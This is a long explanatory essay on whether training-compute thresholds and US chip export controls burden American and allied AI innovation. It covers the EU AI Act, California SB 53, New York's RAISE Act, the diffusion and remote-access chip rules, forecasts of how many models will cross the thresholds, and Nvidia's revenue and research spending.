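# Do compute-based AI rules cost the United States and its allies too much innovation?

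## What compute-based rules are and which are in force

Compute-based AI rules are laws and regulations that apply only above a stated amount of computing power. Some apply to companies that train AI models, and require the developer of any model that took more than a given number of calculations to train to assess its risks, publish safety plans or report accidents. Others apply to trade. A company may need a licence from the US government to send powerful AI chips to certain countries or buyers, depending on how fast the chips are and, since November 2026, on how much computing power a foreign data centre rents to Chinese firms.

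Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* why lawmakers base rules on computing power ("compute"). A large training run needs buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Governments can keep chips away from particular buyers. People can also count arithmetic operations, which they cannot do with a model's capabilities.

Much of the criticism that compute-based rules reduce innovation in the United States and its allies concerns rules that no one ever had to follow. The governor of California vetoed the best-known threshold bill, and the US government never enforced its most ambitious chip rule.

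### Counting the operations in a training run

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of these operations that go into training a model. (It is an amount of work, like kilometres driven; the similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed.)

Nobody needs access to a company's computers to estimate it. For a language model the usual shortcut is

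training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six comes from counting. To process one token, the hardware does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working back through the model to find out how each parameter should change costs about four more.

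Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25, and a little over a third of the 10^26 that American rules use. According to Ansari, frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that pace, the largest models would grow tenfold, the gap between the two thresholds, in about twenty months.

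The shortcut is rough because it leaves out some of the extra computation that long texts require and covers only the main training run, whereas California's statute also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The official figure comes from the developer, and Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the US government has built an independent technical means of checking it.

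### Thresholds for developers

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the Commerce Department about very large computing clusters and about training runs above 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models that learn mainly from biological sequences such as DNA, because even a fairly small one might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Two compute-based laws are now in force, one European and one Californian, and New York's is due to follow within weeks.

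| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations; more than 10^23 for biological-sequence models | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the Commerce Department | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | More than 10^25 FLOP | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | In force: duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
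| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost | Write a safety protocol; be able to shut the model down; hire outside auditors | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish safety information; report critical incidents; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
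| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities." Its developer takes on the systemic-risk duties but may contest the label. The European Commission can change the threshold, but Ansari notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting it as models grow.

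California and New York base their rules on the company's size as well as the model's training compute. In California, a startup that trained a model past 10^26 operations would still have to publish a report on it and disclose critical incidents, but only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must write and follow a full safety framework. This is a partial move towards entity-based regulation, in which rules depend on features of the company instead of features of one model.

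No federal statute sets a training-compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft) are proposals in Congress that would create a federal regulator for the most capable models. None had become law when the newsletter Transformer reviewed them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Congress can still change the definitions that determine how many developers each would cover.

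### Chip controls up to the diffusion rule

Chip export controls are based on a chip's speed, unlike the developer thresholds, which are based on the total computation used. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, released the first of these controls on 7 October 2022, requiring licences to send advanced chips and some chipmaking machinery to China. The bureau tightened the rule a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

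Since that revision, the main measure has been "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Exporting a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China requires a licence. The law firm King & Spalding lists two more rounds of restrictions, in October and December 2024, and describes all four as aimed at specific destinations and end users.

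The AI diffusion rule was a different sort of thing, because it covered the whole world. The outgoing Biden administration published it on 15 January 2025 as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It sorted countries into three tiers:

- Eighteen allies and partners, among them Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could go on buying advanced chips without individual licences.
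- Countries under a US arms embargo, China included, faced a presumption that the bureau would refuse.
- Everyone else sat in between, with a cap. That middle group took in a number of American allies, such as Poland and Israel.

Under the cap, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the bureau would presume in favour of each licence until the chips going to a country reached its allocation, and would then refuse further licences. For most countries the allocation was 790 million units of TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Buyers outside the embargoed countries could each order the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these orders did not count against the national allocation.

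A large operator from the United States or certain allied countries could instead apply once for "universal" status and then build data centres in most of the world without further licences. Operators from other countries not under embargo could apply for a "national" version, which tied them to specified locations. Both statuses came with security conditions.

The rule also put export controls on model weights, the trained parameters that make up a finished model, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that this covered some models that companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology. The controls did not apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Closed models weaker than the best open one were also exempt, even if their training met the threshold, so each stronger open release would have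 exempted more closed models.

### What the Trump administration changed

Companies were to start complying with most of the diffusion rule on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

The replacement took eighteen months, and the law was unclear in the meantime. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress before it could take effect. The law firm Pillsbury told its clients that the diffusion rule was therefore still legally in effect, and that exporters had to judge for themselves how much risk they would run by ignoring it. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) at the end of that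 month narrowed the non-enforcement policy. Exporters still needed licences to supply firms with headquarters in China, because that requirement was older than the diffusion rule.

Policy towards China itself tightened and then loosened. In April 2025 the administration began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the earlier controls, but by July it was promising to grant them. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds.

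The rule that followed in January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which include the H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive (Federal Register, 2026), and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before export. Because the new policy covers only exports from the United States, chips made in Asia must first enter the country, where they incur a 25% duty. ArentFox Schiff suspect that this route lets the government take its share without breaking a statutory ban on charging fees for export licences.

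#### The November 2026 rule

A ban on shipping chips to China does not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that route, known as remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security normally writes such rules, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

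An exporter now needs a licence to send covered chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another embargoed country. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sites that share workloads count together, and the control also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

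The threshold of 12 million equals about 760 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) says in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that this is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre, and the figures support her claim for sites that rent to Chinese firms on any significant scale. At 40% of their peak speed, a typical rate for training, 760 H100s would need more than a year to perform the 10^25 operations at which the EU's duties begin.

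The rule's other main part covers exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters now need a licence whoever the end customer is, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, in which case they file reports instead. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes the official reason for naming these countries as "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

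The same document formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, it kept a licence exception for making and storing chips, and the worldwide reach of the controls on chips that foreign factories make with American technology. While the old rule was unenforced and had no replacement, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

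### The three chip bills in the defence package

An administration can undo its own rules, as has happened in the past two years. Three bills would put tighter controls into statute, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes their contents.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also addresses remote access and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips. The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, bears most directly on allies. It would restrict what the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may sell and service in China, and would give partner governments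 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators replaced a flat ban on servicing with a requirement that ASML get American permission to maintain restricted tools in China.

The sponsors are trying to pass all three as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Jim Banks got the OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support, which Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) called his first signal in favour. Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. As of 4 December, Congress had not released or voted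 on the final package, so none of the three is law.

### Three kinds of cost

People who say these rules "cost innovation" may mean any of three things, and evidence about one is often little help in judging the others.

Compliance cost is the money and staff time a firm spends to meet a rule. Under SB 53, a developer must write a safety framework, publish reports and monitor for incidents. Chip rules also have compliance costs, which can be larger. An exporter applying for an H200 licence must show that the sale will not delay American orders, describe how the customer screens its own users and name certain remote users. It does this work before it knows whether it will get the licence. If it does get the licence, each shipment must still go through laboratory testing before export.

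Lost-sales cost is the revenue that a chipmaker or cloud company forgoes under export controls, together with the research that the revenue would have funded. Only the lost research is strictly a loss of innovation, and it is much harder to observe than the revenue. When the H200 rule appeared, ArentFox Schiff warned that Beijing might not let Chinese companies buy the chips anyway, and American policy does not cause the loss of a sale that China blocks. A sale is also not lost if the chip goes to another buyer, which is a real possibility while manufacturers struggle to keep up with demand, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports they do.

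Access cost falls on buyers. It is what a country or its firms lose when they cannot buy the chips they want, or have to wait for them. Thailand is a recent example. Because the November rule exempts buyers with American headquarters, The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) expects it to favour US cloud companies there over other data-centre operators, whose costs could rise. An American cloud firm might even gain from the rule.

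## Do training-compute thresholds burden startups and open models?

Training-compute thresholds have burdened very few startups so far, because few have trained a model with enough compute to reach them. A small company cannot afford to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations, but it can afford to reach the European threshold of 10^25, and doing so gets cheaper every year. Open-weight models raise a separate problem, because a developer who publishes a model's parameters cannot control what other people do with them.

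### The complaint and the usual answer

In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that big AI companies would use safety rules to build "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from startups and open-source rivals. His firm made a similar argument in 2024 when it campaigned against SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed.

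Critics who worry about the effect on open models object mostly to liability. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that developers would stop releasing open models if the law held them responsible for bad uses of products built on their technology. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided missile. He wanted lawmakers to regulate applications rather than models.

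*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that under SB 1047, a company fine-tuning a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations or less would have made only a "derivative" of it. That protected small firms, but critics still had a real reason to object, because the original developer would have had to take reasonable care over what derivatives of its published weights might do. Trade associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet also argued that the bill's standards were too vague for a company to certify that it had met them.

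The usual answer is that only firms able to pay for a very large training run will reach a compute threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, researchers on AI governance, argued this in 2024, describing the threshold as a first filter that picks out models that deserve a closer look. Biden's Commerce Department took the same view when it proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024. It estimated that no more than 15 companies were above its thresholds for models and computing clusters.

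An ordinary startup would not cross a threshold of 10^26 operations by accident, because a training run that large is too expensive. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that is $140 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million on the same assumptions, and many startups have raised more than that.

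### Who is above the thresholds

The research group Epoch AI lists 33 models through mid-2025 that it believes took at least 10^25 operations to train. They come from twelve developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, the Chinese companies ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu, and the oil company Saudi Aramco. Only two models have an estimate above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the Claude figure is speculative. Eight others have no numerical estimate, so the number above 10^26 could be higher.

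Grok-3 came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the executive order that set the general reporting threshold of 10^26. So as far as Epoch's data show, no model released while the order was in force reached that threshold.

The worry is about how many models the thresholds will cover in the coming years. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would be above each threshold by the end of 2028. They started with the total computing power available for AI and assumed it would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year, a weighted average of two earlier estimates. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided that training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models at least a tenth the size of the year's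 largest used about 90% of the total. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with varied assumptions.

| Source and date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, list to mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Kumar and Manning, forecast for end of 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| Same forecast, end of 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| Same forecast, end of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

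The ranges are 90% intervals. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023 and found every true count inside the range, but this is only weak support because they had fitted the method to data from those same years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a similar forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one. The mid-2025 list is consistent with both forecasts but can't confirm either. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold within months.

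These are counts of models, but companies bear the compliance costs. The 33 models on Epoch's list average just under three per developer. At that ratio, 165 models would mean about 60 developers. I would expect fewer, because the forecast is cumulative and a company that releases a large model every few months adds to it each time.

 The 2028 number is more likely to be a few dozen firms, some of them Chinese companies that sell nothing in Europe.

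Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier. A rule covering only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model yet trained would catch 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with no upward trend, so the growing burden comes from keeping the threshold fixed.

### When adapting someone else's model counts

Most startups adapt existing models and never train one from scratch. Under the European Commission's final guidelines, released on 18 July 2025, a firm that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original (law firm commentary in Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025).

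A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A startup would have to spend about $18 million on computing to reach that, so the one-third rule does not affect a company that fine-tunes Llama on its customer emails. In mid-2025, even the leading labs were putting only 10 to 20% of their training compute into the stages after the main run, according to industry observers cited in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). That share is growing, so the rule may start to matter for well-funded firms that do heavy reinforcement learning on open models.

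### What compliance costs

Few estimates of the cost of complying with threshold rules have been published. In its 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department estimated that reporting would take about 5,000 hours a year for all the companies together. At an assumed $200 an hour, that work would cost $1 million if one company did all of it, or 0.7% of the $140 million computing cost of a single 10^26-operation training run. Split evenly among 15 companies, it would cost each about $67,000, or 0.05% of the computing cost of such a run.

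However, the EU's systemic-risk duties, such as model evaluation, cost more than reporting because they need permanent staff. A hypothetical team of 20 people at $400,000 each would cost $8 million a year. That is about 6% of the cost of a 10^26 run, but 27% of the cost of a run the size of Mistral Large 2, which Epoch estimates at 2.1 × 10^25. A small developer could manage with fewer people, but the burden objection is still strongest for a company just above a low threshold, because fixed costs are largest relative to its training costs.

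Uncertainty about how to count training compute adds to the cost of compliance. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for deciding which activities to include. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count compute spent on generating synthetic training data, or on a run that crashed and had to restart. The EU does count synthetic data. A lab near the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations may need a lawyer to settle such questions, while a lab at 10^27 is well over the threshold however it counts.

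### What has happened in California and Europe

Nobody can test the predictions about SB 1047's effects, because the bill never became law. But some venture investors wrongly warned that founders could go to prison over their models. The draft's perjury clause covered false statements to the state, and legislators removed it before the final vote.

SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, has been in force for eleven months. It is much lighter than SB 1047, which would have required audits and imposed a duty of care. The largest developers had already promised, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publish safety frameworks, so for them SB 53 mostly made an existing practice compulsory. A smooth first year would therefore be weak evidence of how SB 1047 would have gone.

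Europe is the better test, and the French developer Mistral is the obvious case. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed an open letter in July 2025 asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The same month, Mistral agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It raised €1.7 billion that September, and in December it released Mistral Large 3 with open weights. The duties may well have taken up staff time that its American rivals could spare more easily, but they did not stop Mistral from raising money or publishing its largest models.

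Enforcement has been gentle so far. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026) describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the main tool of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, with formal powers in reserve. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was questioning two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, about safety incidents in November.

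Even some supporters of the threshold think 10^25 is now too low. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission, advised using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and Ansari reports that it recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. That would have excluded both Mistral models and nearly all the others on Epoch's mid-2025 list. The code of practice's drafters had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) includes a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, and the Commission lists the threshold as "currently under review". Bertuzzi found in April that the Commission had not committed to a change.

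Three sets of data would help considerably in determining how much the thresholds burden startups and open models. The AI Office could publish how many companies have notified it of a model above the threshold, and how many of those are small. Developers could report the staff hours and outside fees that go to compliance for each covered model. Economists could also look for bunching just below the thresholds, as they do with tax brackets. If the rules are burdensome, unusually many training runs should stop just short of 10^25, and unusually many Californian developers should report revenue just under $500 million.

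### Is training compute a bad measure of risk?

Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 was nearly the opposite of a16z's objection to it. He said the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, had argued that summer in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that small models keep overtaking large ones. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger open model released in 2023, a year earlier. By the usual formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and training the Llama model took 7.2 × 10^23, less than a fifth as many.

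Better algorithms are the main reason. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer can match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^25 about two and a half years later.

In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an April 2024 post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, policy researcher Dean Ball described a dilemma for lawmakers. If they leave the threshold alone, it comes to cover much of the industry as computing gets cheaper. If they raise it to keep up with the frontier, smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities while staying below it. Companies already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason.

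Reasoning models further weakened the link between training compute and capability. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, does better when it uses more computation to answer a question, and that computation isn't part of training. Epoch thinks the small versions of these models were probably below even 10^25. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the EU threshold and the old American one don't cover computation during use, and lists other ways to get frontier capability below a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

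Ball's later Hyperdimensional post, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, adds that developers might split a run among many data centres. A developer that split a run of 10^26 operations among five sites would still have the same duties under the developer thresholds, because the total would not change. But splitting would defeat detection, because no single data centre would handle the whole run.

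Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. Erben and colleagues accept that the link between compute and capability has weakened, but say that every other measure available before release is worse. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that when models get equal time on each question, the one with more training still tends to do better. They would pair the compute threshold with tests of capability and update both regularly. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry lobbying submission in Germany, also accepts compute as an imperfect proxy for now, and asks for a capability-based option beside it.

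The EU can already apply its rules to models below its compute threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should use this power on ESM3, a biology model trained with 10^24 operations. The objection that thresholds miss dangerous small models conflicts with the objection that they burden startups, because rules that reach smaller models would cover more startups.

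### Ball's turn to regulating companies

In 2024 Ball wanted to stop using compute as a trigger for regulation, except for some reporting at the frontier. He granted that a compute trigger had suited the Biden order, which he thought was meant to get four big companies talking to the government. A year later, he and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed instead regulating any company whose annual spending on AI research and development exceeds a set amount, such as $1 billion.

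A spending test is attractive because companies change more slowly than models. The test covers a lab whether the lab's progress comes from bigger training runs, longer reasoning or a secret algorithm, and it can also address risks outside the model, such as an employee stealing that algorithm. It excludes startups by design. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

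They admit that the main weakness of a spending threshold is that dangerous capabilities might spread to companies far below it. Three months earlier, Arnold and Bernardo, both of the Institute for Law & AI but writing for themselves, had preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer, arguing that compute tracks risk more closely.

California's and New York's laws use a developer's revenue to decide who faces their heavier duties, while Ball and Ramakrishnan would use spending. A lab that raises billions from investors before it sells anything would escape the heavier duties in both states, but it would not escape a $1 billion spending test. Ball nonetheless came to view California's approach more favorably, and in September 2025 he praised SB 53's drafters for respecting technical reality.

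### How Anthropic and OpenAI have moved

OpenAI was more supportive of regulation at first. In May 2023 Sam Altman, its chief executive, asked the Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, saying that such rules should be federal. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

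Anthropic, by contrast, became more supportive of regulation, though unevenly. It asked for amendments to SB 1047, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. A year later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that labs could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, notes that much of this was already law in Europe.

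On 30 November 2026 OpenAI came back to thresholds with a different measure. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

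perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next. A model that always gives the right fragment a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Unlike a FLOP count, the number improves when algorithms do, which deals with much of Hooker's objection.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects a perplexity limit to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. In 2024, o1 caused the same problem for training compute as a measure. A perplexity limit would be no easier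 for startups, because a lab can estimate its FLOP before it pays for a run but learns its perplexity only by training the model.

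## What chip export controls cost American firms and allied countries

Chip export controls have cost American firms far more than training-compute thresholds have. When the Trump administration began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use, more than the $4.0 billion it spent on research that quarter. But Nvidia's research budget has kept growing, so it is harder to show that the controls have reduced innovation much. Most of the costs to allied countries are still to come. The US government never enforced the diffusion rule, which allies complained about most, and the rule that now restricts buyers in five countries is just over two weeks old.

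### Nvidia's argument

Designing a chip costs about the same whether a company sells a thousand or a million of them, so every sale in China helps pay for the next design. If Washington closes that market, Nvidia has less to spend on research. The customers it loses buy from Huawei or another Chinese supplier, which then has more to spend on its own research.

The loss is harder to reverse because programmers write AI code for a particular kind of chip. Most have written it for Nvidia's chips, using its CUDA software. Chinese engineers who can't get Nvidia chips learn to use Huawei's. In its quarterly report for May to July, Nvidia (2026) tells investors that being shut out of China "helped our competitors build larger developer and customer ecosystems to challenge us worldwide".

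The effect could then spread through open-weight models. Developers in many countries use Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. If those models come to run best on Chinese chips, a company in Brazil that adopts one would have a reason to buy the chips too. Eventually much of the world's AI would run on technology that the United States neither sells nor controls.

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls a failure and said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. His written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), is much milder. In it, he still wants the world's AI infrastructure to use American technology, but he doesn't mention Huawei or lost research funding. He also says that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other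 country. That is close to the aim of the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill to give American buyers priority, which Nvidia opposed.

Jensen Huang has changed his position most on smuggling, and he now accepts stricter enforcement of the existing export rules, but he has not asked for tighter rules. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the committee (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He promised to share information with the government and described new compliance posts and software for detecting diversion. On the controls themselves, he said only that the government sets policy and Nvidia complies. In his statement he endorsed none of the three chip bills in the defence package, and as recently as August Nvidia was warning investors that compulsory tracking features could make its chips less secure.

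### Sales, write-downs and research spending

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, gave the figure on an earnings call. Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter in its results release, so these sales were about 2% of the total.

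In the previous quarter, Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong accounted for $7.9 billion, or 8% of its total revenue. The $7.9 billion can include gaming chips, which Nvidia is still allowed to sell in China, and products that Chinese companies had shipped to other countries.

The table uses the headquarters measure. Its figures come from Nvidia's report for the July quarter. The April-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the July-quarter figures.

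| Quarter ended | Revenue | From customers based in China | Research and development | Share buybacks and dividends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44.1bn | $9.7bn (22%) | $4.0bn | $14.7bn |
| July 2025 | $46.7bn | $4.0bn (9%) | $4.3bn | $9.9bn |
| April 2026 | $81.6bn | $4.6bn (6%) | $6.3bn | $20.4bn |
| July 2026 | $96.2bn | $7.9bn (8%) | $7.1bn | $25.7bn |

Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers fell by more than half in the middle of 2025, but its research spending still rose. In the October quarter, the company returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, about three times its total operating expenses, including research. A shortage of money is not currently limiting its research.

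The lost revenue could still be large in principle. In November 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of that month's earnings call. If Nvidia won all of it and spent 7.4% of the revenue on research, as it did in the July 2026 quarter, its annual research budget would rise by $3.7 billion, or 13%, from about $28 billion now. This estimate is high because Nvidia would have competitors and could not supply that many extra chips today.

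The write-downs are better evidence of harm, because the H20 had complied with the rules until the government changed them. Besides the $4.5 billion charge, Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter, and its rival AMD warned of a charge of up to $800 million on its own chip for China. Nvidia took another $0.4 billion charge on the H200 in the first half of its 2027 financial year, which began in late January 2026. As Nvidia argues, a chip can take years to develop and may face a new restriction by the time it is ready, which makes investing in new designs riskier. Stable rules would reduce that risk, even if they were strict.

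Beijing is responsible for some of the recent losses. The US government started granting H20 licences in August 2025 and H200 licences in February 2026, but Nvidia reports that the Chinese government restricted the sales both times. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia has now stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, and its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, did not explain why. China had been trying to replace foreign chips since well before 2022. American controls plausibly gave it more reason to do so, but nobody can say how many H200s it would have let in without them.

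### Why a lost sale can cost nothing

Suppose the controls stop Nvidia from selling 100,000 chips in China at $30,000 each, or $3 billion in total. If its suppliers are working at full capacity and an American cloud company buys the chips at the same price, Nvidia loses nothing and the American company gets its chips sooner. If the suppliers have spare capacity, no other buyer replaces the Chinese ones, and Nvidia loses about $2.25 billion in gross profit, given its gross margin of about 75%.

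The market has been much closer to the first case. Cloud companies had sold out of computing capacity in November 2025, according to VectorShift, and Nvidia still reported supply constraints in August 2026. Nvidia also had to absorb the 25% duty on H200s bound for China because it could not pass the cost on to customers, so a sale in America at the same price would have been more profitable.

Chips that Nvidia had already made for China were an exception. In mid-2025 it sold about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China, far less than the $4.5 billion charge.

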